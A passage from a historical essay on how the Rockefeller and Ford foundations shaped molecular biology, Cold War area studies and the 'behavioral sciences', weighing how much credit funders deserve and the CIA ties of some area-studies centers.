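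The calculation also assumes that each laureate's chance of support was independent of the others', which is false, since some worked together on the same grant, as Beadle and Tatum did. Suppose the eighteen had instead been nine pairs, each supported or not as a unit. A total of fifteen or more would then require at least eight supported pairs, and with a share of one half the chance rises to about 2 percent, five times the earlier figure. Small errors in classification matter too. If two of the fifteen had received only trivial help, the count would fall to thirteen, and the chance of thirteen or more, again with independent laureates and a share of one half, would be about 5 percent. Beadle decided who belonged on the list after everyone knew which discoveries had mattered, and the foundation had funded him too.

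Weaver's nineteen-year gap is also less impressive than it sounds. The Rockefeller Archive Center dates the program from 1933 to 1951. The midpoint of that period is 1942, and the midpoint of the prize years falls between 1959 and 1960. A foundation that spread its support evenly over the program, with no foresight, would therefore have funded future laureates an average of about seventeen and a half years before their prizes. The long gap does at least show that the officers were not just funding people who were about to win.

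Even if the foundation selected excellent scientists, that would not settle whether its money created molecular biology. The same problem arose with Wickliffe Rose's fellows. To credit the foundation with the field, one has to show what its grantees did differently because of the grants.

### Two versions of the field

The answer also depends on what people mean by molecular biology. Olby distinguishes a broad version, which Weaver and others had in mind in the 1930s and 1940s, from a narrower one that took shape after 1953. The broad version used new instruments to explain living things by the structure of their large molecules. Its most explicit practitioner was William Astbury at the University of Leeds. He used X-rays to work out how keratin, the protein in wool, stretches and shrinks, and his laboratory took the first X-ray photographs of nucleic acids, the chemical family that includes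 DNA. The narrower version dealt mainly with how DNA stores genetic information and how cells use it to make proteins.

Most early molecular biologists thought that genes were made of protein and that nucleic acids played a minor role, a view they later abandoned. García Deister (2011), in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*, describes a 1945 application in which Pauling and Beadle proposed fifteen years of work on the central problems of biology, at a cost of $6 million. The research that the foundation supported at the time focused on proteins. This focus reflected a mistaken view of what genes are made of, but much of the money was still well spent, because X-ray methods and ultracentrifuges also work on other molecules, and a physicist who has learned some biology can move to other problems.

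The best early evidence that DNA carries heredity came from a different part of the Rockefeller philanthropies. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, at the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research in New York, found that DNA from dead bacteria could give living bacteria a new heritable trait. Simon Flexner, Weaver's harshest critic in the 1934 review, had directed the institute until 1935. Kohler writes that Flexner let department heads pursue whatever basic problems they thought important, which was almost the opposite of Weaver's policy. A single discovery cannot settle which policy was better, but it complicates any claim that Rockefeller money succeeded because Weaver chose a field and planned its growth.

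The field's institutions came later still. The *Journal of Molecular Biology* appeared in 1959, and Olby attributes it to Kurt Jacoby of Academic Press, who had to persuade the scientists that they needed a journal. Crick said he began calling himself a molecular biologist because he was tired of telling inquiring clergymen that he was a "mixture of crystallographer, biophysicist, biochemist, and geneticist". The historian Bruno Strasser, who has compared Europe's first molecular biology institutes, finds that molecular biologists became a recognizable community only when those institutes opened, around 1960.

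By then governments were paying for much of this growth. After Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958, France set up an agency to fund research, and its advisers on molecular biology included Jacques Monod of the Pasteur Institute. García Deister notes that French science would now depend less on American support. In Britain, a government working group under John Kendrew asked in 1968 for well-funded centers and changes in biology teaching. Some biochemists were outraged because they regarded molecular biology as part of their own subject, and one called molecular biologists "biochemists practising without a licence".

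In 1933, the foundation's officers set out to bring physical methods into existing biological subjects. Weaver named the result only five years later, and he never tried to turn biophysics into a profession. This history fits poorly with the Rockefeller Foundation's later guide to building networks, which presents the program as an example of starting with a clear goal, a new field that could sustain itself, and so knowing when to stop.

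### Abir-Am's challenge

In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged the usual view that the foundation had played a central part in the rise of molecular biology. Drawing on three case studies, she argued that Weaver's grants had moved techniques from physics and chemistry into biology, which hastened the study of life at the molecular level but did not found the discipline of the 1960s. A 1934 grant that Kohler describes fits her account well. It paid for the chemist Harold Urey and a group of biologists and biochemists at Columbia University to do biological experiments with heavy water.

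Abir-Am also claimed, more provocatively, that physicists had colonized biology. Their subject had higher prestige, and they entered biology with machines they were best qualified to operate. She thought the later success of molecular biology owed more to biological thinking than to this equipment.

*Social Studies of Science*, which had published her article, printed four replies in 1984, by Olby, Edward Yoxen, John Fuerst and Ditta Bartels. Olby argued that Weaver's support for Astbury and Pauling had been important, and Bartels asked whether the funding policy had succeeded or failed. Yoxen doubted that the transfer of techniques was the central issue. As García Deister explains his position, the foundation tried to select problems, experimental systems and methods together and to coordinate the results, partly to change what biologists accepted as an explanation. If officers described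 a problem in terms of molecules from the start, only a molecular answer would be acceptable. Fuerst similarly held that physics had defined the problems of molecular biology as well as supplying its tools.

Abir-Am replied that Yoxen and Fuerst had mistaken the officers' philosophy for their policy. Weaver and his colleagues may well have believed that physics would one day explain life, but in her view their grants paid for the movement of machines and skills between laboratories. She also thought it too simple to explain a whole discipline by one patron's policy.

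The colonization claim is the weakest part of her case. Olby (1990) accepts that status and power played a role, but he does not believe that the newcomers lacked biological ideas, and he notes that many of the founders were not physicists. Crick, Delbrück and Maurice Wilkins had trained in physics, but Perutz was a chemist, Salvador Luria had studied medicine, and Watson, Monod and François Jacob were biologists. Biochemists contributed some of the most useful methods. Erwin Chargaff used chromatography, a way of separating mixtures, to show that DNA differs in composition from one organism to another, which undermined the belief that DNA was too repetitive to carry genetic information.

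One of the foundation's longest collaborations does not look much like a conquest either. From the mid-1930s until 1957 it supported a group that the physicist Leonard Ornstein, at Utrecht, and the microbiologist Albert Kluyver, at Delft, had set up to measure light in biological experiments. Wilbur Tisdale, a foundation officer in Europe, told Weaver in July 1935 that the biologists had at first been lost in Ornstein's laboratory and the physicists just as puzzled by the biology. Kluyver had thought he knew something about accuracy until he saw how often Ornstein checked his light sources. In a similar project at Chicago, work suffered when the physical chemists had no biologist to work with.

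Abir-Am's argument about techniques holds up better. García Deister extended it with the case of the operon, a group of genes that a cell switches on and off together. In 1961 Jacob and Monod proposed how the bacterium *E. coli* controls the genes it needs to digest lactose, the sugar in milk. One gene makes a repressor, a protein that keeps the others switched off. Lactose disables the repressor, and the cell starts to make the enzymes that digest lactose.

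Historians have often treated this as the solution to one of the fundamental problems that the foundation wanted scientists to attack, but García Deister argues that nobody had posed the problem in advance. Jacob was studying viruses that lie dormant inside bacteria, while Monod, on another floor of the Pasteur Institute, was studying how bacteria adjust their enzymes. They gradually realized that their results might have a common explanation. Pauling's 1945 application did not list gene regulation among the great problems of biology. The foundation did help Monod, mostly by supplying apparatus in the mid-1950s.

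This is good evidence that a funder can assist a discovery without having defined the problem. It is weaker evidence against Yoxen's account of the 1930s, because the foundation was already moving into agriculture by the time Jacob and Monod did this work. Weaver quite possibly had more influence over the choice of problems when he had fewer rivals.

### Managers and motives

Kohler asks instead what kind of job Weaver had created for himself. He calls Weaver a "manager of science", an executive who set priorities for a large area of research, looked for its weak points and found people to work on them, but did not supervise the experiments. At about the same time, Walter Fletcher was developing a similar role in Britain as secretary of the Medical Research Council, a government body. The American agencies that funded science after the war were much larger and relied on panels of scientists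 to judge proposals, so their directors had less freedom to act on their own judgment.

In a later book, *Partners in Science* (1991), Kohler argued that Weaver cared less about solving particular problems than about helping people who worked across disciplines. This is hard to reconcile with Yoxen's view that the foundation organized research around selected problems. It agrees fairly well with Abir-Am, since a manager can change how scientists work, and with whom, without founding a discipline.

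Lily Kay gave a darker account in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), a history of biology at Caltech under Rockefeller patronage. She saw the program as part of a larger project of social control, in which understanding life at its most basic level would eventually help experts manage human behavior. Weaver's February 1934 report on a "new science of Man" supports her reading of what he told the trustees.

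Kohler's evidence makes it doubtful that this ambition guided the later grants. The month after that report, Raymond Fosdick invited Weaver to his home and warned him against overselling the program to the trustees or supporting "bizarre" projects. Over the next four years, appeals to usefulness became less common, and sex research and hormones left the program. Kay and Kohler disagree about whether the molecular program carried out the plan for a "science of Man" or retreated from it. Kohler seems more convincing for the years after 1937, but Kay may still be right about why the trustees approved the program. Neither view settles how much the grants contributed to biology.

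### Dividing the credit

Credit is easier to assign for parts of the field than for the whole. The foundation has a fairly strong claim to have spread the instruments, especially the ultracentrifuge, and a good claim to have changed some careers, most clearly Delbrück's.

The foundation's claim to the underlying idea is weak, since, according to Kohler, the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan and his school were already promoting it. Nor was Weaver the first at the foundation to support the methods. In 1930, two years before Weaver took up his post, Max Mason made grants for X-ray crystallography to Max von Laue, William Bragg and Pauling because he thought the technique might in time prove useful in biology.

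Without Rockefeller money, governments would probably have paid for much of the same work after 1945. If so, the foundation gave molecular biology a head start of at most about twelve years. This could still have been very valuable, since researchers who learned to use the machines before the war could train others afterwards, but it is a smaller achievement than creating a field that would not otherwise have existed.

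Any estimate of the benefit should also allow for what the grantees would have done instead. A chemist who takes up proteins gives up other work, and nobody counts the discoveries that work would have produced. Henry Dakin, a biochemist whom the foundation consulted in 1934, feared that a plan would interfere with scientific talent, and recommended "more scientific opportunism".

The applicants Weaver turned down may be the nearest thing to a control group. If those who narrowly missed a grant took up molecular problems almost as often as those who received one, the money probably changed little. The comparison would be imperfect, because the officers presumably refused the weaker proposals and some applicants had turned to biology only after hearing that the foundation would pay for it.

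## Area studies from the first Russian institutes to Ford's withdrawal, 1945–1970s

Area studies is the joint study of one region of the world by people from several disciplines. A Russian program, for example, teaches the language together with the country's history, politics, economy and geography. Its center usually borrows teachers from ordinary departments and lets the university award the degrees, so area studies grew into a large field without becoming a discipline. The Rockefeller Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation, another foundation, paid for the first postwar centers. The Ford Foundation then spent almost $300 million on international studies between 1952 and 1969. Without adjusting for inflation, that is more than three times what Weaver's division at the Rockefeller Foundation spent on all the natural sciences and agriculture in 27 years.

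### Wartime classes

Before the Second World War, area studies was small and insecure. American universities had produced about 400 doctorates in the field by 1940, but it was uncertain whether most programs would survive the next semester, according to *Beyond Growth* (Lambert, Barber and colleagues, 1984), a review that the Association of American Universities carried out for the Department of Defense. The Rockefeller Foundation was already funding the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), which represents scholarly associations in the humanities, to run summer institutes in Chinese and Japanese and later in Russian, Turkish and Arabic. On the eve of the war, a dozen institutions taught at least one of these languages with Rockefeller money, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center.

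The army then needed such teaching on a much larger scale. Between June 1943 and December 1945, the Army Specialized Training Program taught languages and area courses to 16,307 service members at 55 colleges and universities. Intensive language classes took up at least 60 percent of the time, and the rest went to the history, society and politics of the country. On many campuses the staff wrote the materials while teaching the course. Qualified teachers were also scarce. In one Turkish program, almost everyone who taught about the area came from Greece or Yugoslavia, and Lambert and colleagues imply that this affected what the students learned about Turkish history.

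The army closed the program when it ran short of soldiers, but universities had learned how to combine language classes with courses from several departments. In 1944 the Rockefeller Foundation invited Carnegie officers, university scholars and veterans of the military courses to discuss a peacetime version.

### Columbia and Harvard

Columbia University reached an agreement with the Rockefeller Foundation before the war ended. Its Russian Institute opened in the fall of 1946 in a row of brownstones on 117th Street, according to Marshall Shulman, later its director, quoted in Chen (2020). The first director, Geroid Robinson, had run the Soviet division of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime intelligence agency.

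The government badly needed the institute's graduates. In March 1946 the government employed about two dozen experts on the Soviet Union. Two years later the new Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had 38 Soviet analysts, only 12 of whom spoke any Russian, according to *The Cold War's Organization Man* (*Humanities* magazine, 2009). In 1948 Harvard opened its Russian Research Center with $740,000 from Carnegie, then the largest grant of its kind.

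Between 1946 and 1954 the Rockefeller Foundation spent just over $8 million on area studies. Its grants supported Slavic studies at Stanford, Far Eastern studies at the University of Washington and Near Eastern studies at Princeton, as well as programs abroad, including in Mexico City and Leiden. Like Wickliffe Rose in the 1920s, the foundation's officers generally backed universities that were already strong. Because they feared that the new programs would be shallow, they looked for scholars who knew both a discipline and a region, which was unusual then. Joseph Willits, who directed the foundation's social science division, had warned in 1944 that teaching without research would turn into "travelogue reporting".

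Growth was modest at first. A national survey counted 14 organized programs in 1947, and another, using the same criteria, counted 25 in 1951. New doctorates in international studies rose faster, from about 100 in 1948 to 225 in 1951. The new centers can account for little of that increase, since a doctorate takes years and many of these students must have begun before the centers had much to offer.

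### Philip Mosely as grantee, adviser and grantmaker

Philip Mosely, who succeeded Robinson at Columbia in 1951, had by then worked for universities, a foundation and the government, often at the same time. He was a historian of Russian diplomacy and had spent two years in Moscow in the early 1930s. Soon after Cornell hired him in 1936, he won a Rockefeller grant to expand Russian studies there. During the war he worked for the State Department, advised the Rockefeller Foundation and took part in two of its conferences on area studies. He promised to join the foundation's staff when the war ended, but instead joined the Columbia institute that the foundation was funding.

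Mosely was also the founding chair of the Joint Committee on Slavic Studies, which the ACLS and the Social Science Research Council set up in 1947. Since almost no American scholar could visit the Soviet Union, the committee spent much of its time getting them material to read. In 1953 it worked out which American libraries should hold which Soviet newspapers and journals, and how to protect them from overzealous postal inspectors. In 1956 it organized a microfilm edition of material at the Library of Congress. It also backed a weekly digest of translations from the Soviet press, which never covered its costs and depended on CIA subsidies that were secret, though many people in the field knew about them. Everyone who studied the Soviet Union needed these materials, but no individual scholar had much reason to spend years assembling them. This is perhaps the best argument for having a funder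 coordinate a young field.

Another of Mosely's projects shows the risks. After a CIA-backed plan to resettle émigré Russian scholars at a Washington institute failed, he built a successor at Columbia that paid émigrés to write about Soviet life. The Ford Foundation funded it through the East European Fund. Mosely sat on the fund's board, and one of his students ran the program. He also advised Ford directly and, later, the federal office that gave grants to area centers.

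Ford needed outside experts like Mosely, much as the early Rockefeller trustees had needed the National Research Council. But so few Americans knew the Soviet Union well that the best judges of a proposal were often the applicants' friends, teachers or rivals. *Humanities* describes the resulting leadership as a self-selected network dominated by Columbia and Harvard. The network produced good research tools and trained many students, but younger scholars elsewhere had little say and later resented that.

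### Ford's fellowships and university grants

Ford became the main outside funder of area studies in the early 1950s, when it was also starting a program in the behavioral sciences. The foundation began by funding individuals through the Foreign Area Fellowships, which opened in 1952. That October, The Harvard Crimson's *Ford Foundations Grants Given to 4* (1952) reported awards to 83 college graduates working on Asia and the Near and Middle East. One of the four winners at Harvard would study in Japan for two years, and another would spend a year at the American University of Beirut.

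Philanthropy Roundtable's *Area Studies Programs* reports that the fellowships totaled $35 million over two and a half decades, or about $1.4 million a year. Large grants to universities came later. Programs at Indiana, Northwestern, Michigan, Yale and elsewhere received $15 million in 1960 and $21 million in 1961. This order made sense because a university that wanted a Middle East center in 1952 would have found few qualified people to hire, and a student who won a fellowship that year could be a young professor by 1960.

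Ford did not follow the sequence strictly, as its early support for Mosely's émigré program shows. And it could start with people because Rockefeller and Carnegie had already paid for places to train them. In a region with no such centers, fellows would have had to learn mostly abroad or from a few isolated specialists.

Estimates of Ford's total spending vary widely, mainly because they measure different things. The highest comes from *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*, a history of the exchange programs by someone who helped run them.

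| Source | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy Roundtable | $35 million | About 25 years | Fellowships for students and scholars |
| Philanthropy Roundtable | $15 million | 1960 | Grants to institutions for area studies |
| Philanthropy Roundtable | $21 million | 1961 | Programs at several universities |
| Lambert and colleagues | Over $270 million | 1953–1966 | International studies at 34 universities |
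| *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* | Almost $300 million | 1952–1969 | International studies in the United States and abroad |

The last two totals overlap, so they can't be added together. The larger one covers more years and includes spending abroad. Both cover international studies as a whole, and Lambert and colleagues say only that "a substantial portion" went to language and area programs. The grants of 1960 and 1961 account for $36 million, so most of the university money must have come in other years or gone to other kinds of international study.

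Even so, Ford's $270 million for 34 universities averaged about $8 million each, roughly what the Rockefeller Foundation spent on area studies between 1946 and 1954 at all the universities it supported.

The number of language and area programs that met the minimum standard of the earlier surveys grew from 25 in 1951 to about 300 in the 1960s, out of about 600 self-described programs. One estimate put the number of specialists in 1970 at about 13,000. But many programs were small. A later count of Latin American programs found 20 with comprehensive graduate teaching, 40 with some graduate work, and about 120 that taught only undergraduates.

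The Ford Foundation credits its fellowships and wider international training program with producing a generation of experts who were active well into the 1990s. The claim is plausible, but it does not show how many of them would have entered the field without Ford. Comparing the fellows with students who applied and were rejected would help estimate this, as a similar comparison would for Weaver's program.

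### Title VI

The federal government returned to the subject after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act the next year. Its Title VI authorized grants for university centers, fellowships and research on neglected languages. In March 1959 the Office of Education named Arabic, Chinese, Hindustani, Japanese, Portuguese and Russian as its priorities. Three months later it added 18 more languages, including Swahili, Korean and Khalkha, the main language of Mongolia, and it soon added another 59.

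Elmer Staats, the head of Congress's audit office, reviewed the results twenty years after the act in *Study of Foreign Languages and Related Areas* (1978). He reported that the government had provided about $229 million through fiscal 1978, including $88 million for fellowships, $81 million for centers and $47 million for research. Between 1959 and 1976, students who had taken at least fifteen credit hours of language and area courses at the centers earned 8,620 doctorates, 23,590 master's degrees and 63,240 bachelor's degrees.

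Title VI cannot be credited with all these degrees, because it paid only about 11 percent of the centers' costs. The language figures are also hard to interpret. Between 1960 and 1974, college enrollments in Chinese and Japanese each grew about sixfold, to roughly 10,600 and 9,600. Enrollments in all the less commonly taught languages rose from about 12,000 to 64,000, but Hebrew accounted for more than a third of the increase, and Korean fell from 168 students to 87 although it was on the government's list. Staats warned against attributing national trends to the program. He added that nobody had worked out how many specialists the country needed, so he could not say whether the funding was too high or too low.

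Ford's early money probably made more difference per dollar. According to *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges*, it was essential for launching the programs, whereas federal grants mostly supplemented work already under way. Together, the foundations gave area studies a head start of about twelve years before Title VI, much like the one Rockefeller money may have given molecular biology. They deserve less credit for the federal program, because Congress acted in response to Sputnik. Without the existing centers, though, the Office of Education would have had far fewer places to fund.

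### How much did area studies owe to the Cold War?

McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, told an academic audience in Washington that the first great center of area studies had been the OSS. He meant it as praise, but in the 1990s the historian Bruce Cumings opened *Boundary Displacement*, a critical account of the field, with the same remark. He argued that the government and the foundations decided which countries scholars would study and in what terms, with communism as the framework for China and modernization for Japan.

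Cumings's most specific evidence comes from Mosely's papers. In May 1953 a Ford board approved a set of studies of individual countries. Six days later Paul Langer, who was helping to plan them, wrote to Mosely that the first step would be to consult Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA. Langer asked how much responsibility Ford should take for the researchers' political reliability, and whether to give the agency their names. Another memorandum called the contact a courtesy, "merely to keep interested government agencies informed". That October Dulles and several of his officials attended a Ford conference on fellowships in Soviet and Slavic studies, where participants suggested refusing awards to people with certain political loyalties. In 1955 Mosely agreed to arrange for a CIA recruiter to interview students at the Russian Institute.

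Cumings also draws on Sigmund Diamond, who documented close ties between Harvard's Russian center and both the CIA and the FBI. Cumings reports that in the late 1950s Ford followed the model of the earlier funding of Columbia and Harvard and decided to spend at least $30 million on Chinese studies, which McCarthy-era investigations had badly damaged.

These documents show that leading scholars and Ford's staff dealt with the CIA regularly and discreetly, but not that the agency chose or vetoed particular projects. Some of Cumings's details need checking. He calls Mosely a Bulgarian émigré, although Mosely grew up in Massachusetts. He also quotes a 1948 letter in which a Rockefeller officer praised "the intelligence function which the Institute could perform for government", but the letter concerned the failed institute for émigrés, not the centers at Columbia or Harvard. His conclusion is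 narrower than his examples might suggest. He accepts that honest and independent scholarship was possible in the early centers, but holds that the centers' secret ties compromised them as institutions.

Some research did reach conclusions that its sponsors may not have welcomed. The US Air Force paid Harvard to interview Soviet refugees between 1948 and 1951, and the researchers concluded that the Soviet system was fairly stable and that its people would not greet American invaders as liberators. The armed forces also didn't rely on the universities for routine training. They built their own language school, which had produced more than 120,000 graduates by the early 1980s. Lambert and colleagues found little direct connection between the military and the campus programs, though their review argued for closer cooperation, which gave them some reason to stress the distance. A lack of joint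 training also doesn't rule out private advice from a few senior professors like Mosely.

The historian Zachary Lockman gives a broader reply in *Field Notes*, based on his work in the archives of foundations, universities and scholarly organizations. He considers it "simplistic" to treat area studies as essentially a product or servant of the national security state. The ACLS, with foundation money, had been trying since the late 1920s to interest scholars in the non-Western world and to improve language teaching. During the war, the idea of area studies took shape in several places, including the OSS. Private foundations paid for the new centers for more than a decade before the federal government did. Lockman also doubts that scholars of the Middle East, the region he studied most closely, had much effect on policy.

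Lockman does not deny the intelligence ties, and part of his disagreement with Cumings comes from the choice of region. Cumings's best documents concern Soviet and Asian studies, where the government's interest was strongest. Private funding is also weak evidence of independence, since Ford discussed some of its plans with the CIA. Lockman's prewar evidence is stronger, because the Rockefeller Foundation was funding Chinese and Japanese classes in the 1930s, before the Cold War began.

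The degrees from Title VI centers also support his view. Latin American studies had produced 2,688 doctorates by 1976, nearly twice as many as Soviet and East European studies. The Cold War probably explains the amount of money better than it explains the original idea or what most students chose to learn.

### Ford leaves and the universities pay

In 1967 newspapers revealed that the CIA had secretly subsidized social science research on several campuses, including a substantial part of the budget of the Center for International Studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The agency had also created sham foundations that paid for young Americans to travel to the Soviet Union as tourists. Many younger scholars, already angry about the war in Vietnam, rejected the close relationship with government that Mosely had spent his career building. Others preferred to write for their own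 disciplines' journals.

Funding for area studies was declining at about the same time. Ford ended its International Training and Research Program in 1966 or 1967, soon after Bundy became the foundation's president, although universities kept spending the last grants for years. Congress passed an International Education Act that might have replaced some of this support, but never appropriated money for it. Foundation and federal funding for Russian and East European programs both dropped sharply in 1969. By the mid-1970s, Ford was funding centers for international security and withdrawing all but token support from area programs.

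Title VI nearly disappeared as well. The White House requested only $1 million for fiscal 1973 and nothing for 1974, but Congress provided $12.5 million and $11.3 million. The government still cut the number of centers it supported from 107 to 46 in 1973 and made existing centers compete for their grants. By 1983 the number had risen to 76.

Most of the field survived because universities were already paying for it. In a national review published in 1973, Lambert found that they had covered about 80 percent of the costs in 1971. That share partly reflects the recent loss of outside money, but even before 1969 the federal government had provided less than 13 percent of the funding for the major Russian and East European programs. Foundation grants had helped universities hire people and start courses. Many of the specialists held tenured posts in ordinary departments, so universities could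 not easily dismiss them when Ford withdrew.

Federal grants also helped centers raise money from other sources. Center officials told Staats that the prestige of a Title VI award helped them win funds from their own universities, and the National Academies described a similar effect for grants made between 1991 and 2006.

The programs survived but were weaker. The New York Times' *Area Studies* (1977) reported that some university officials were reluctant to spend their own money on area specialists, partly because social scientists had long looked down on interdisciplinary work. It also reported that language enrollments had fallen 30 percent since 1968. The figures in Staats's review show a fall of about 18 percent, all of it in commonly taught languages such as French and German, while enrollments in less common languages doubled. The larger problem was the loss of social scientists.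 Lambert and colleagues found that few new social scientists were training in area studies and that universities were not replacing many of those who retired.

The field never developed the distinctive kind of knowledge its early supporters had promised. Lockman writes that the national committee for Middle East studies worried almost from its founding in 1951 about the lack of a common theory or research program. Scholars eventually stopped looking for one and accepted that a region and a set of institutions held them together.

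National organizations could not rely on a university to pay their staff. The International Research and Exchanges Board, which sent American scholars to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, was probably the most exposed. Between 1953 and 1974 Ford gave the board and its predecessor, a committee of universities, nearly $7 million, while the State Department gave less than $5 million. As Ford withdrew, the State Department was expected to provide more than half of the budget for 1976–77. The history of the exchanges warned that the board might become "a government instrument". The earlier committee had turned away highly qualified applicants from the RAND Corporation in 1957 because of their ties to the government, but the board gave RAND employees travel grants in 1975.

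## Ford's behavioral sciences program and the Stanford center, 1949–1957 and after

While Ford was starting its fellowships for the study of foreign regions, it was also trying to make research on human behavior more scientific. From 1951 to 1957, a small division under Bernard Berelson, a specialist in public opinion and mass communication, paid for interdisciplinary research, mathematical training and a new center in California. Its subject was less clearly defined than that of area studies. The "behavioral sciences" began as a name Ford's planners chose, and the universities that took the money often had to guess what it covered.

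### The Gaither report

The Ford Foundation was a minor Detroit charity until 1947, when Henry Ford's death left it with 90 percent of the Ford Motor Company's stock. By 1951 it had an estimated $417 million, more than the Rockefeller Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation together, according to *A “Not Particularly Felicitous” Phrase* (Pooley 2016), a history based on Ford's archives. The foundation commissioned a study of what to do with the money. Karl Compton, a trustee and the president of MIT, recommended H. Rowan Gaither to lead the study. Gaither was a lawyer who chaired the RAND Corporation, a research organization funded by the Air Force.

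Gaither recruited a committee of academics, which met four times between late 1948 and May 1949. By the second meeting the members had agreed that Ford should concentrate on the social sciences. Congress seemed likely to leave those subjects out of the planned National Science Foundation, and the Cold War made them look urgent. The committee also commissioned a survey of existing funding, which nobody had done for the Rockefeller boards in 1928. The survey confirmed that the social sciences were short of money, but the members had made up their minds before it was finished.

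Over the summer Gaither's staff drafted a broader plan with five program areas. The first four were peace, democracy, the economy and education. Area Five, "individual behavior and human relations", would produce basic knowledge for use in the other four. The archives contain no explanation of why the plan grew, though Pooley suspects the staff had learned how rich the foundation was going to be. The trustees approved Area Five in February 1950 and the whole plan that September. The Gaither report, as people came to call it, is dated November 1949 but came out in the fall of 1950.

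### What the name included

Donald Marquis, the committee's psychologist, seems to have introduced the term "behavioral sciences" at Ford in January 1950. He worried that congressmen and businessmen confused social science with socialism. He also wanted to separate research that used the methods of natural science from what he considered a mixture of common sense, philosophy and history. He may have picked up the term at Yale's Institute of Human Relations, the Rockefeller-funded center where he had worked before the war and where the psychologist Clark Hull was using it by 1940.

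William McPeak, a former journalist on Gaither's staff, told the trustees that "behavioral sciences" meant sociologists, anthropologists and psychologists, "particularly the more scientific ones". It could also include psychiatrists and geneticists who studied behavior. History, economics and political science were outside this core. Pooley thinks that had little to do with the nature of the subjects, since political science and economics already fell under Ford's program areas for democracy and the economy. At other times Ford used the term for all quantitative social science. A June 1951 planning memorandum listed a definition by Marquis among the remaining tasks, but there is no sign that he wrote one.

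In practice, "behavioral sciences" meant a style of work that many social scientists had learned in wartime agencies. Teams from several disciplines studied a problem together, using surveys, statistics and mathematical models, and looked for general laws of behavior. In 1972 Marquis said that he had been "young, eager, overconfident" and would no longer defend so narrow an approach.

Ford's effect on vocabulary is unusually easy to trace. Pooley searched JSTOR, an archive of academic journals, and found fewer than 15 articles and reviews that used the term "behavioral sciences" in the five years after the war. There were almost 125 in the next five years, 1,130 in the five after that, and more than 4,500 between 1965 and 1969. The archive itself grew much more slowly. Pooley also checked how many of the early uses came from four scholars who had promoted the term independently of Ford, and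 found no more than three a year through 1955. These findings are better evidence of a funder's influence than any count of Nobel prizes, because the four scholars' uses give a rough idea of how far the term might have spread without Ford.

It is much harder to say how many of those who adopted the name "behavioral sciences" changed their research. The Harvard psychologist Gordon Allport said in 1955 that he was not entirely happy with the name, but would not object "lest Cinderella miss her chance to ride in a golden coach". Simon Flexner had warned Weaver's trustees about scientists of this kind in 1934. Few researchers call themselves behavioral scientists today, but the term survives in the names of journals, associations and government programs.

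### Berelson's grants

Ford's first national president, Paul Hoffman, called the behavioral sciences a good field in which to "waste millions and get nothing". Robert Hutchins, one of his deputies, thought the plan "utter nonsense". Gaither nevertheless hired Berelson, then dean of the University of Chicago's library school, in August 1951. Hutchins had the files record that he had nothing to do with the appointment. Berelson worked out a program with Gaither, Marquis and Hans Speier, the head of RAND's social science division. They revised it five times after interviews and conferences around the country, and the trustees approved it in early 1952.

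By then Ford had given away $3 million under Area Five. In the summer of 1950 it wrote to 13 universities offering them unsolicited grants of $100,000 to $300,000 each for research on human behavior. According to a rough estimate in an internal review, at least a quarter of the money went to purposes Ford did not intend, such as routine expenses at Yale and Chicago and overhead at Harvard. In 1953 Berelson gave five of the universities another $50,000 each to survey their own work in the behavioral sciences and have outside scholars review the results. The surveys made people angry, and Berelson later counted them a failure, saying that "you can't reform universities in that way."

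Ford's planners had some warning of this because they had studied Yale's institute. In its first five years, the institute had produced little interdisciplinary work, partly because the money went straight to the departments and senior professors were not interested.

Other grants were more specific. Ford paid the Social Science Research Council to teach mathematics to social scientists at summer institutes, the first in 1953. Applicants needed only one semester of college mathematics, which suggests that most were far from ready to use the methods Ford wanted them to use. Speier's proposal for an institute to study psychological warfare became an $875,000 grant for research at MIT on international communication. Berelson also commissioned inventories of established findings from several leading scholars. None succeeded, and he eventually co-wrote one for the whole field.

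Accounts of the program's total spending differ widely. Science for the People's *Ford Foundation and Social Control* puts it at over $23 million. Empire ADC's guide to the *Ford Foundation records, Behavioral Sciences Division, Office Files of Bernard Berelson, 1951-1966* counts 218 grants worth nearly $24 million to 85 institutions. In *The Constitution of Behavioralism*, Hauptmann (2009), a political scientist who worked from Ford's records, also reports about $24 million. But Pooley reports almost $42 million, citing McPeak's December 1961 appraisal for Ford.

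Nobody seems to have reconciled the figures. McPeak wrote four years after the program closed and may have included later payments or related grants that did not go through Berelson's division. The lower figure seems safer for the division itself because it comes with a count of grants. That is about $110,000 a grant and $4 million a year. Without adjusting for inflation, the annual figure is roughly twice what Weaver spent each year on biology, but far less than Ford's university grants for international studies.

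### From training school to hilltop retreat

The largest grant went to the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. It grew out of a proposal by two Columbia sociologists, Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton, for an institute where experienced researchers would train advanced graduate students and junior scholars. Frank Stanton, the president of the broadcaster CBS and an old associate of Lazarsfeld's, told an interviewer for Columbia University Libraries (2006) that Lazarsfeld had passed the idea to Berelson, who "carried the infection" into Ford. Stanton was speaking nearly forty years later and wrongly thought that Berelson had taken his doctorate at Columbia, so his account is less reliable on the center's origins than on the work of its board, which he chaired.

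Lazarsfeld did not get the training school he wanted. Herbert Simon, Edward Shils and others opposed the plan, and for a time the whole project seemed likely to fail. According to Berelson, whose recollections Hauptmann used, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer saved the project with an enthusiastic speech at a meeting with Ford officials. Stouffer had led the army's wartime surveys of soldiers, the most admired example of the team research Ford hoped to encourage. Gaither decided that Lazarsfeld was not the right person to run the center and asked Stanton to become chairman.

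When Ford announced the board in February 1953, it still presented the center mainly as a way to train more people. A planning group had found "a critical shortage of highly trained men", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Buck and Sears Directing Behavioral Study*. Ford planned to spend $3.5 million over six years, mostly on opportunities for promising young PhDs. Stanton's fellow directors included Harvard's provost Paul Buck, the psychologist Robert Sears and, by Stanton's account, Clark Kerr of the University of California at Berkeley. Berelson and others at Ford had picked most of them.

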